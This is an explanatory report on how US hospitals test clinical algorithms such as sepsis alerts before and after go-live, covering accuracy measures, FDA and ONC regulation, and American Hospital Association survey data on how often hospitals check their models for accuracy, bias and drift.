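# How hospitals test clinical algorithms before use and monitor them afterwards

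## Who tests a clinical algorithm, and at what stage

A clinical algorithm is software that turns patient data into a score, an alert, an image reading or text that staff use in care. The term covers both large neural networks and point scores that a nurse could add up on paper. Hospitals mostly buy these tools instead of building them. The developer, who built the algorithm, has normally tested it on records from other places, and a regulator may have looked at the results. The deployer, the hospital or health system that uses the algorithm, has to find out whether it works on local patients and keeps working.

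Sepsis alerts are probably the best-known kind of clinical algorithm. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and late treatment can kill, so hospitals run software that scans patients' charts for early signs. Epic, a large American vendor of electronic health records (EHRs, a hospital's main patient-record software), supplies one called the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic also supplies the Deterioration Index, which combines vital signs, laboratory results and nursing observations into one score for the risk that a ward patient will soon get much worse.

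Other tools come from specialist companies. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviews two of them: KATE, which uses emergency-department records to suggest how urgently each patient needs care, and an image reader that checks scans for blood clots in the lungs and moves suspicious ones up the radiologist's list. Generative tools, which use a language model to write notes, summaries, messages or answers, come from EHR vendors and separate firms. A typical one drafts the doctor's note from the audio of a consultation. Some academic hospitals also write their own algorithms, for instance to predict which patients will return within 30 days.

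### From request to local validation

Suppose a mid-sized hospital is considering the sepsis alert that its EHR vendor offers. The request goes first to a governance committee, which approves, restricts or withdraws algorithms. At this intake stage, the committee asks what problem the alert should solve and whether an alert is the way to solve it. If nurses already screen every patient for sepsis twice a shift, the alert has to work better than that screening. Somebody also has to decide who receives the alert and what that person then does. An alert that arrives in a routine software upgrade can miss this stage because nobody had to request it.

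In *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence*, a science advisory from the American Heart Association, Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025) suggest that hospitals only now setting up such a committee judge a tool on its fit with the hospital's strategy, ethics, usefulness and effectiveness, and financial performance. They also want the effort spent on evaluation to match the risk. That seems sensible because committees have limited time, and a tool that drafts appointment letters can do less damage than one that prompts clinicians to prescribe antibiotics.

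The committee next checks the developer's evidence to see whether the alert has worked anywhere, and on patients like the hospital's own. It needs to know which hospitals supplied the test data, in which years, and how the developer decided that a patient had sepsis, because billing codes, clinical criteria and a doctor's decision to treat identify different patients. It also needs to know whether the alert comes before doctors suspect sepsis. An algorithm that uses antibiotic orders as an input can score well by flagging patients already suspected of having it.

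Local validation then measures the algorithm's accuracy on the hospital's own patients. Analysts run it on past admissions, such as last year's, and compare its output with what happened. For a sepsis algorithm, they first have to define sepsis, decide how far ahead of the diagnosis a warning must come to count, and choose whether to measure accuracy per value or per patient. A score that updates every 15 minutes produces 96 values per patient per day, so the two measures can be quite different.

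### What the accuracy figures mean

An alert fires when the score passes a threshold. Each patient is then either flagged and septic (a true positive), flagged but not septic (a false positive), septic but not flagged (a false negative), or neither (a true negative). Three of the usual measures are ratios of the number of patients in these groups.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the alert flags: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
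- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom the alert leaves unflagged: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives).
- Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who do have sepsis: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).

PPV is the one that staff notice on a shift, and it depends heavily on how common sepsis is. If *p* is the share of patients who have the condition, then

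PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)].

An imaginary alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% runs on 10,000 patients in each of three settings.

| Share of patients with sepsis | Patients with sepsis | Correct flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (an intensive care unit, say) | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 2% (general wards) | 200 | 160 | 980 | 14% |
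| 0.5% (a low-risk unit) | 50 | 40 | 995 | 4% |

Sensitivity and specificity are identical in all three rows, but nearly half of the alerts are correct in the first row, while in the last a nurse answers about 26 alerts to find one patient with sepsis. A developer can therefore report an accurate PPV from intensive care that is of little use to a general ward. In practice, sensitivity and specificity also shift when patients are sicker or healthier than those in the original test.

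Developers most like to quote the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. With three septic patients and four others there are 12 such pairs, and if the septic patient scores higher in 10 of them, the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the AUROC only compares patients with sepsis against patients without it, it would be the same in all three rows of the table if the scores in each group were spread in the same way. It therefore doesn't show how many false alarms a ward would get.

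The AUROC also doesn't show whether the predicted risks are accurate. An algorithm is well calibrated if its predictions match how often the condition occurs, so about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk of sepsis should go on to develop it. If accurate predictions were all halved, patients with a true risk of 20% would be given a risk of 10%, but the AUROC would stay the same because the ranking of patients wouldn't change. A quick check of calibration is to divide the sum of the predicted risks by the number of patients who developed the condition. A result near 1 means that the predictions are right on average, though they may still be too high for some groups and too low for others. Calibration matters most where the hospital acts at a specific risk threshold, such as calling a doctor whenever the predicted risk passes 15%.

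All of these figures are estimates, and a small hospital's estimates are rough. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, a hospital needs about 2,500 admissions to collect 50 cases. If the alert catches 40 of the 50, the measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. If the hospital then splits the cases by age or ethnicity, the intervals become so wide that it could miss a serious difference between groups.

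### From silent trial to retirement

Past records are tidier than live ones because errors have been corrected and late results are filed under the time of the blood draw. So the hospital may next run a silent trial, also known as shadow mode, in which the algorithm runs on live data but the staff giving care don't see its output. The trial tests whether the alert performs well on data as they arrive and shows how many alerts a ward would get per shift. Because the scores are hidden, they can't influence treatment and distort the comparison with real outcomes. A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the alerts.

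Hospitals can't test whether an algorithm improves care until go-live, when its output first reaches staff or patients in real care. An accurate alert may do no good if nurses dismiss it, or if it goes off an hour after the doctor has ordered antibiotics. A hospital can start with one ward, or compare wards with and without the alert, to see whether treatment comes sooner and patients do better.

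Monitoring means checking repeatedly after go-live that the alert still works, with someone responsible for acting on the results. The main reason to do this is drift, a change over time in patients, data or practice that can alter an algorithm's accuracy even when the software stays the same. For example, a hospital might open a cancer center, which changes its mix of patients. The laboratory might switch to a new test that reports in different units. Or doctors might begin ordering a blood test for every feverish patient when they once reserved it for the sickest, so that having a result is no longer a warning sign.

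Accuracy also gets harder to measure once the alert is live. If the alert prompts a nurse to act early and antibiotics keep the patient from ever meeting the definition of sepsis, that success looks like a false alarm in the log.

When monitoring reveals a problem or the developer releases a new version, the committee has to decide whether to keep the alert and in what form. It can change the threshold, ask for retraining, go back to the earlier version, limit the alert to certain wards or retire it. A new version is to some extent a new algorithm, so the earlier results may no longer hold and at least part of the local validation needs repeating.

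The sequence above is closer to what experts advise than to what the average hospital does. In *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) examined 25 reviews of the field. The literature consistently recommended monitoring after go-live, but the methods, the thresholds for action and the responses to a bad result all varied. Evidence from live systems in routine care was sparse. El Arab and colleagues warn that the reviews may rely on many of the same underlying papers, so agreement among them is weaker support than it looks.

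### What the developer and the regulator have already tested

A developer normally tests an algorithm on past records, often part of the same data used to build it. Results from hospitals that had no part in building it (external validation) are better evidence, but developers don't always have them. Conteh and colleagues describe a model for predicting readmissions that reached an AUROC of 0.96 on past data with no external validation. Hispanic and Asian patients together made up less than 2% of its training data, and nobody had checked its accuracy by subgroup. They also cite a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose AUROC fell from above 0.95 on public datasets to about 0.70 in use at several hospitals. Performance can drop like this even when the developer is honest, because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping, and an algorithm learns record-keeping habits as well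 as medical patterns from its training data.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. It had authorized more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices by the end of 2025, according to Conteh and colleagues. Many devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the developer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Clearance covers a particular product for a stated use. The FDA does not test the product at each hospital that buys it, so even a cleared image reader may be used with scanners and patients on which its developer never tested it. Developers can also agree certain future changes with the FDA in advance, in a predetermined change control plan, and then make those changes without a new review.

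Much of the software inside an EHR never goes through this process. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed decision-support software from the legal definition of a device if it meets four conditions. First, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the software must not acquire, process or analyze medical images or certain signals, which is why image readers generally do need FDA review. Second, it must work with medical information about a patient or similar material. Third, it must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Warnings about drug interactions and standard sets of orders based on guidelines typically satisfy this condition, according to CITI Program, a training provider. Fourth, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it must let the professional independently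 review the basis for a recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software.

A developer that believes its product meets all four conditions can sell it without applying to the FDA, though the agency may later disagree. The lack of a clearance does not mean that the FDA has found the product safe.

Sepsis alerts are hard to place under the FDA's exemption from device rules. The FDA's guidance on the exemption, revised on January 6, 2026, includes an example of software that predicts cardiovascular risk from established clinical data. Such software can fall outside device rules, but predicting imminent events would make it a regulated device, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. A sepsis alert surely predicts something imminent. Yet Bayesian Health did not announce what it called the first FDA clearance for a continuous AI sepsis monitor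 until May 2026, in a release carried as Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. If the company is right about being first, the continuous sepsis alerts that hospitals had been running for years had no such clearance. El Arab and colleagues recount that the Epic Sepsis Model was already in wide use when outside researchers tested it and found that it distinguished septic patients from others poorly.

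The January revision loosened the rules slightly. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options had trouble qualifying for the exemption. The FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Arnold & Porter point out that the agency did not define "clinically appropriate", so developers have some room to interpret the term. Gonzalez and Newberger note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment and that the text does not specifically mention AI. Because the revision is guidance, it describes the agency's current thinking and creates no legally enforceable duties,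 according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*.

Over the next year, the FDA plans to finalize guidance on AI-enabled devices and draft advice on generative AI, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write specific rules for algorithms that academic hospitals build for themselves. He argues that these algorithms should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* support the idea.

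### What binds or guides a hospital in late 2026

For algorithms that the FDA doesn't review, the most useful federal rule for a governance committee has been HTI-1, which binds EHR developers. It was issued in 2024 by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies EHR software. Hospitals rely on that certification to take part in some Medicare programs. The rule made developers of certified software disclose facts about the predictive tools they offered, including who developed and funded each tool, what it was for, which uses were out of scope, and what data the developer used for training and testing. The descriptions had to be in plain language and accessible to the user on screen, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Since January 2025, the disclosures have covered 31 "source attributes", and developers have also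 had to apply risk management to the tools, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

Both requirements are about to end. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and all of the disclosure requirements, known as "model card" requirements. The final rule, HTI-5, released on October 26, 2026, removes only 14 criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still removes both the source attributes and the risk-management duties, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. GAO's November review, *Department of Health and Human Services*, reports that most of the rule takes effect on December 28, 2026, so the old requirements still apply in early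 December.

ONC argued for dropping the model card disclosures on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance was discouraging investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. It is hard to dispute that clinicians rarely opened them, but a large majority of the public comments opposed the change, and some pointed out that the real readers were a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. Nonalgorithmic notes that relying on the FDA would also leave out the many EHR tools it does not review. Hospitals can still demand the same facts by contract, and ask for them again at each update. A large health system probably has the bargaining power to get them, but a small rural hospital may not.

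The non-discrimination rule does bind hospitals directly. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, and a 2024 regulation applies it to "patient care decision support tools", a phrase broad enough to cover paper scores. Since May 2025 hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. ONC was still relying on the rule in October 2026. The rule is a narrow check, because a hospital can comply without measuring sensitivity or PPV, and the duty to look for risky tools depends on their inputs. One widely used algorithm did not use race as an input but still underestimated how ill Black patients were, because it used past spending as a stand-in for medical need.

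Conteh and colleagues list other agencies and laws that each cover part of the subject. The Medicare agency influences hospitals through payment, quality reporting and the conditions for taking part in its programs. The privacy law HIPAA governs the patient data that algorithms use, and the Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive claims. No single body coordinates them. States have added their own laws, and California's are among the strictest on disclosure.

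In September 2025, the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. They recommend that hospitals set up a governance structure, check locally for risk and bias, continuously monitor quality, report safety events confidentially, train staff, and protect privacy and data security. Hospitals do not have to follow the guidance to be accredited.

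The European Union's AI Act goes further on paper, placing duties on the deployers of high-risk systems as well as on developers. A hospital must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it operates, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. If the hospital controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency triage, and in August 2027 for AI in products already under EU safety law, which in the original Act included medical devices. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 delayed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

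## Surveys of what hospitals say they check

Most national figures on whether American hospitals test their algorithms come from one source, the American Hospital Association's (AHA) annual information technology survey. ONC, the federal office that issued the HTI-1 disclosure rule, has funded the survey. The AHA added questions about predictive algorithms in 2023. Analysts have since published three years of answers about which hospitals use these algorithms, but only two years about which hospitals check them.

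### Who fills in the form

The AHA asks the chief executive of every hospital in the country to have the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT complete the survey. That person is typically the chief information officer, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a brief by federal staff (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025). The published figures cover nonfederal acute care hospitals. More than 2,200 of these responded each year, with response rates of 58% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 55% in 2025.

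Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* that hospitals that don't respond are more often small, rural and outside any health system than those that do. To correct for this, analysts use size, ownership, region and similar facts to estimate how likely each hospital was to respond, then give more weight to answers from hospitals that were less likely to respond. For example, if one in three hospitals of some type responds, each response counts three times.

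Weighting corrects the mix of hospitals, but it assumes that the third of hospitals that answered otherwise resemble those that did not. A small rural hospital with someone free to fill in a long health IT survey may well be better staffed than its neighbors. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that weights can't correct for unmeasured differences.

### How many hospitals use the tools

In 2025, 81% of US hospitals used some kind of AI, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). One sentence in the paper gives 66% for predictive AI, but that is the share of hospitals that used both kinds. The paper's table and conclusion give 69%. The survey's definition of AI includes ordinary statistical scores, such as the APACHE IV score for intensive-care patients.

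The most common use of AI was drafting consultation notes, at 73% of hospitals. Predicting inpatients' risks, which includes sepsis alerts, came next at 70%, and 55% used AI to help read medical images. So the tools described in the previous section are now common in American hospitals.

### Why the published checking rates disagree

The survey asks what share of a hospital's predictive models have been evaluated using data from the hospital or its health system. Respondents answer separately for accuracy, for bias and, since 2024, for evaluation or monitoring after go-live. The options are "all", "most", "some", "few", "none" and "don't know". Analysts have differed on which of these answers to count as checking.

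Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and four colleagues published an early analysis of the 2023 answers in *Health Affairs*. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, as McDill (2025) reports in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*. Chang and colleagues give 80% and 73% for the same year, but they include hospitals that had checked only some or a few of their models. Their figures fall to 63% and 44% when they count only hospitals that had checked all or most, so Nong's team almost certainly used the stricter count.

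Most press coverage omitted this distinction. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025) said that 56% of hospitals did not report evaluating for bias. By the looser count, about half of those hospitals had evaluated at least a few models, and only about 27% of all hospitals had evaluated none or couldn't say.

The 2024 figures differ for a similar reason, and because analysts started from different groups of hospitals. Chang and colleagues looked at 1,587 hospitals whose predictive models were integrated with the EHR. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) also included hospitals that used models only outside the EHR, for a total of 1,752.

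| Year | Analysis | Models a hospital must have checked to count | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nong's team | All or most (probably) | 61% | 44% | Not asked |
| 2023 | Chang and colleagues | All or most | 63% | 44% | Not asked |
| 2023 | Chang and colleagues | At least a few | 80% | 73% | Not asked |
| 2024 | Everson and colleagues | All or most | 65.6% | 52.9% | 53.3% |
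| 2024 | Chang and colleagues | All or most | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| 2024 | Chang and colleagues | At least a few | 82% | 74% | 79% |

Everson's figures are lower than Chang's on the same count, and the wider group of hospitals is enough to explain the difference. About a tenth of that group uses models only outside the EHR. If fewer than one in five of those hospitals had checked most of their models, the averages would fall by about as much as they do. Huang and colleagues analyzed the data separately and got 70.7%, 56.9% and 58.1% for 2024, which matches Chang's stricter count. All of these teams used the same survey answers, so their agreement shows that they calculated the figures correctly, but not whether the hospitals answered accurately.

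Everson and colleagues also counted how many of the three checks each hospital applied to most or all of its models. They found that 46.7% of hospitals applied all three that widely and 32.6% applied none that widely. The second group would include a hospital that had checked two of its five models for accuracy and, it seems, one whose respondent ticked "don't know". The paper's discussion therefore goes too far in saying that these hospitals followed none of the practices. In Chang's figures, only about 3% to 5% of hospitals said they had checked no models for accuracy, for bias or after go-live.

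### What "don't know" does to the figures

In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy. The figure was 21% for bias and 18% for monitoring. Chang and colleagues appear to include these hospitals in the total, which has the same effect as counting them as "no". Leaving them out raises the share that had checked all or most models from 71% to about 84% for accuracy, from 57% to 72% for bias and from 58% to 71% for monitoring. If every hospital with a "don't know" answer had in fact checked all or most of its models for bias, the true figure would be 78%.

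It is hard to say how to count "don't know" answers. A data team at the health system's headquarters might have evaluated the algorithm without telling the local information officer, who would then answer "don't know" even though the check was done. But the respondent is supposed to be the person at the hospital who knows most about its health IT. If that person can't say whether anyone is monitoring the sepsis alert, the hospital is probably not well placed to notice when the alert goes wrong.

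The share of hospitals unsure who had built their models also rose, from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, according to Huang and colleagues. It is unlikely that so many hospitals forgot this within a year. It seems more likely that the survey form changed, or that different people filled it in at a few large health systems. Such a change could also be inflating the "don't know" answers about evaluation.

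### Which hospitals check less

The following figures from Chang and colleagues are for 2024 and use the stricter count, which includes only hospitals that have checked all or most of their predictive models.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
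| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| All others | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Under 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Nonprofit | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Uses the market-leading EHR (Epic) | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another EHR | 52% | 45% | 49% |

System members are 35 percentage points more likely than independent hospitals to report checking accuracy, while the gap between the largest and smallest hospitals is only nine points. Part of the reason may be the wording of the question, which covers evaluations on data from the "hospital or health system". If a system's analysts test an alert on patients at its main teaching hospital, all of its small rural hospitals can truthfully report that someone has evaluated the alert, whereas an independent hospital has no sister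 hospital whose work it can count. Such an evaluation is weaker than local validation at each hospital, because the alert's PPV will be lower wherever sepsis is rarer.

Nong's team found that in 2023 hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to evaluate their models locally, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that had built some of their own models were also more likely to do so, presumably because people who can build a model can also test one. The team's list of possible reasons for not checking included cost, a lack of technical capacity and a belief that it isn't required.

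The gap in accuracy checks between hospitals with different EHR vendors is 28 points, nearly as large as the gap between system and independent hospitals. The table compares raw averages, so Epic's customers may check more because of something Epic provides, or because they differ from other hospitals in size, wealth and system membership.

The rates in the for-profit row look odd. At 83%, 83% and 81%, they are the highest of any group, and only for-profit hospitals report checking for bias as often as for accuracy. They also did so in 2023, at 85% for both. A few chains may have given the same answers for all of their hospitals. The share of for-profit hospitals with self-developed models also fell from 83% to 43% in one year, and it seems more likely that a few head offices changed their answers than that many hospitals changed their software. Chang and colleagues attribute some large shifts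 in the data partly to decisions made at system level. If so, the 222 for-profit hospitals in the 2024 sample represent far fewer independent responses.

Far fewer independent hospitals than system members use predictive models, so low checking rates at independents don't necessarily mean that more of them run unchecked algorithms. In 2024, 37% of independents had such models in their EHR, compared with 86% of system members. Combining these shares with the checking rates suggests that roughly 22% of all independents and 21% of all system members had models but could not report checking most of them for accuracy. For bias, the figures are about 26% and 33%, so unchecked models are, if anything, more widespread among system members. Among hospitals that use such models, independents are still less likely to have tested them.

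The gap between the two groups also seems to be growing. Nong told the Association of Health Care Journalists that the team wanted to see whether it was widening or narrowing in the 2024 data (*Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, 2025). The share of hospitals checking accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independents. It rose from 69% to 80% among hospitals using Epic and changed little among those using other vendors. Two surveys are weak evidence of a trend, especially since fewer hospitals responded in 2024.

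### Who is accountable for evaluation

In the 2024 survey, hospitals also reported who is accountable for evaluating models, and they could choose more than one answer. The most common answer was a committee or task force specifically for predictive models (66% of hospitals), followed by department leaders (60%), a committee for clinical decision support in general (56%), a designated senior executive (55%) and IT staff (41%). Only 3% said that none of these was accountable.

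Three-quarters of hospitals named more than one party, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues liken this to banking, where the staff who use a financial model, a separate risk team and internal auditors each check it. The comparison seems generous to hospitals, because banks give each group a distinct job, whereas a hospital that names four parties may have divided the work carefully or may never have decided who is responsible for it.

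About 97% of hospitals could name somebody accountable for evaluating models, but only 58% said they had evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after go-live. Many hospitals evidently assign responsibility for evaluation before they evaluate or monitor most of their models in use.

### Whether careful hospitals are slower to adopt generative tools

Everson and colleagues asked whether hospitals experienced in checking predictive models were the first to adopt generative ones. In 2024, 31.5% of all hospitals had a generative tool integrated with their EHR, and another 24.7% planned to have one within a year. Among hospitals that used predictive models, adoption varied with how many of the three checks they applied to most or all of those models.

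| Checks applied to most or all predictive models | Already using generative AI | Planning to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% |
| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The paper's abstract reports that hospitals with robust evaluation were more likely to be planning to use generative tools than already using them, but the raw figures are equal, at 40.2% each. The stronger result comes from a regression that adjusts for size, ownership, EHR vendor and other characteristics. Among hospitals that were using generative tools or planning to, those doing all three checks were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be using them already than those doing only one (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 19.6).

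Everson and colleagues suggest that thorough hospitals want more evidence before they commit. That is plausible, but the comparison group is small, because only about 10% of these hospitals did exactly one check. For-profit hospitals reported the most checking of any group, and in 2024 only 6.5% of them used generative tools, while 51.4% planned to. The regression adjusts for ownership, but if a few chains decided for all their hospitals, it can't fully separate caution from those chains' purchasing schedules.

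Any early caution about generative AI faded quickly. By 2025, 61% of hospitals had generative tools in their EHR, slightly more than the combined share that were using them or planning to in 2024. Richwine and colleagues report that 12% of all hospitals used generative AI but no predictive models. These hospitals may have had little practice checking either kind.

### What a "yes" proves

Two hospitals can truthfully report having evaluated most of their models for accuracy after doing very different checks. In one hypothetical hospital, analysts ran a full year of admissions through every alert and compared the results with patients' charts. In another, the vendor calculated a few figures from the hospital's records when it installed the software in 2019, and nobody has looked at them since.

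The form gives sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy, and equal false-positive rates across patient groups as an example for bias. It doesn't define an adequate evaluation. A hospital can say yes without having tested the model on a minimum number of patients or retested it after an upgrade, and a model that failed its evaluation still counts as evaluated. The survey collects no test results or committee minutes to back up the answers. It relies on one respondent per hospital, with a closing question about whether the chief information officer has reviewed the form.

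People also tend to give answers that reflect well on their employer. Huang and colleagues list this among the limits of their data, along with faulty memory and differing ideas of what counts as machine learning. Hospitals have little reason to falsely report that they have checked few or none of their models, so those answers are more credible than reports of thorough checking. The 71% who say that they have checked most models for accuracy probably include a good many whose checks a statistician would consider inadequate.

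Counting models rather than patients also gives equal weight to a sepsis alert that scores every inpatient and a tool that predicts missed appointments. Hospitals that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up were less likely to report local evaluation than those using them for inpatient risk, and Nong's team thought that hospitals might be underestimating the danger of administrative tools. The Association of Health Care Journalists describes how clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, looked into an EHR scheduling tool that double-booked patients who seemed likely to miss their appointments. The tool based its predictions partly on ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. If both patients turned up, each got less of the clinician's time. The health system chose to offer flexible appointments, telehealth and help with transport instead. An accuracy test could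 have missed these problems, since the tool might have predicted missed appointments quite well.

*Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller survey with more precise questions about what organizations measure. In autumn 2024, the researchers sent it to the 67 nonprofit health systems in the Scottsdale Institute, a membership group, and 43 systems returned one completed response each. Of these, 74% said they always measured how much staff used their AI tools. Only 17% said they always measured effects on health equity, and 12 systems said they did so rarely or never.

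All but one of the 43 systems had net patient revenue of at least $1 billion, compared with about three quarters of all US health systems. The 17% that always measured equity is far below the 57% of hospitals in the AHA survey that had checked most models for bias, although such large systems would be expected to check more than most. The two questions differ, since a hospital that tested a model for bias once could say yes to the AHA without always measuring equity, but the gap still suggests that much of the checking for bias is occasional. It also raises doubt about the 2024 monitoring figures, because a hospital that only counted how often doctors opened a tool could have called that monitoring.

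In Poon's survey, among health systems developing or using such tools, 38% reported a high degree of success with tools that predict patients' risks, such as sepsis alerts, and 19% with diagnostic tools, compared with 53% for clinical documentation. The respondents were executives, mostly information officers, and by "success" they may partly have meant that staff use the product.

### Why the years are hard to compare

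The AHA's 2024 and 2025 survey results on predictive AI are not directly comparable. Chang and colleagues report that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their EHR in 2024, while Richwine and colleagues report 57% for 2025. It is very unlikely that one hospital in seven stopped using predictive AI. The 2025 form asked separately about tools inside and outside the EHR, which probably led some hospitals to classify the same software differently. Chang's team also left "don't know" answers out of the adoption figures, while Richwine's counted them as hospitals without AI.

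Richwine and colleagues say that hospitals' use of generative AI more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, but their comparison overstates the growth because the 77% for 2025 includes tools outside the EHR and the 2024 figure does not. Counting only tools inside the EHR, use nearly doubled, from 31.5% to 61%.

Rates of checking can be compared only between 2023 and 2024, when the questions on accuracy and bias appear to have stayed the same. The share of hospitals that had checked most of their models rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The share that had checked at least a few barely changed, so the improvement, if it is real, came from hospitals that already checked some models and began checking more. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing also rose from 36% to 61% over the same period, so the models hospitals were asked about in 2024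 may not be the same kinds of tools as in 2023.

The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) repeats the questions about evaluating predictive models and adds a matching set for generative tools, in which accuracy includes the usefulness of the generated text. It also rewords the monitoring question to specify monitoring "of accuracy, bias or impact", so a drop in reported monitoring from 2024 to 2025 might only reflect the stricter wording. Richwine and colleagues used the 2025 survey to study adoption and report no figures from it on how many hospitals check their tools.

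Commercial surveys don't fill the gap. One by the research firm Eliciting Insights, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*, found that 75% of 120 health systems used at least one AI application, up from 59% in 2025. It measured adoption, and its 2025 figure is far below the AHA's 81% of hospitals for the same year, which shows how much results depend on whom a survey asks and how. Black Book, another research firm, found that only 29% of hospitals had AI policies in force and 48% were still drafting them, according to HIT Consultant. A third reported that it was unclear whether IT, quality or compliance teams were responsible for AI. Black Book presented these numbers alongside advice that hospitals spend more on AI governance, so they deserve less weight than the AHA's. They are consistent, though, with the suspicion that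 nobody can be clearly in charge when a hospital names several accountable parties.

In its 2026 survey, the American Hospital Association (2026) kept the questions on evaluation and accountability and extended the survey to AI agents that complete tasks on their own. The association also asks for the first time whether hospitals routinely use particular tools, including sepsis alerts and software that flags bleeding on head scans. The evaluation questions still cover all of a hospital's predictive models together, so if a hospital reports that it uses a sepsis alert and has checked most of its models, readers can't tell whether it checked the alert.

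## Hospitals' own accounts and interview studies

Details of who evaluates a hospital's models, what they measure and whether they have ever rejected a tool come mainly from papers in which health systems describe their own review programs. A hospital can tell the AHA that it has evaluated most of its models without giving any of these details. Four systems have published enough to compare: UW Health (University of Wisconsin), Duke Health (North Carolina), Stanford Health Care (California) and UC Davis Health (California). All four are academic systems with ready access to statisticians and ethicists, and insiders wrote every account. Most of the detail dates from 2022 to 2024, so some procedures have probably changed.

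### Who sits on the committee

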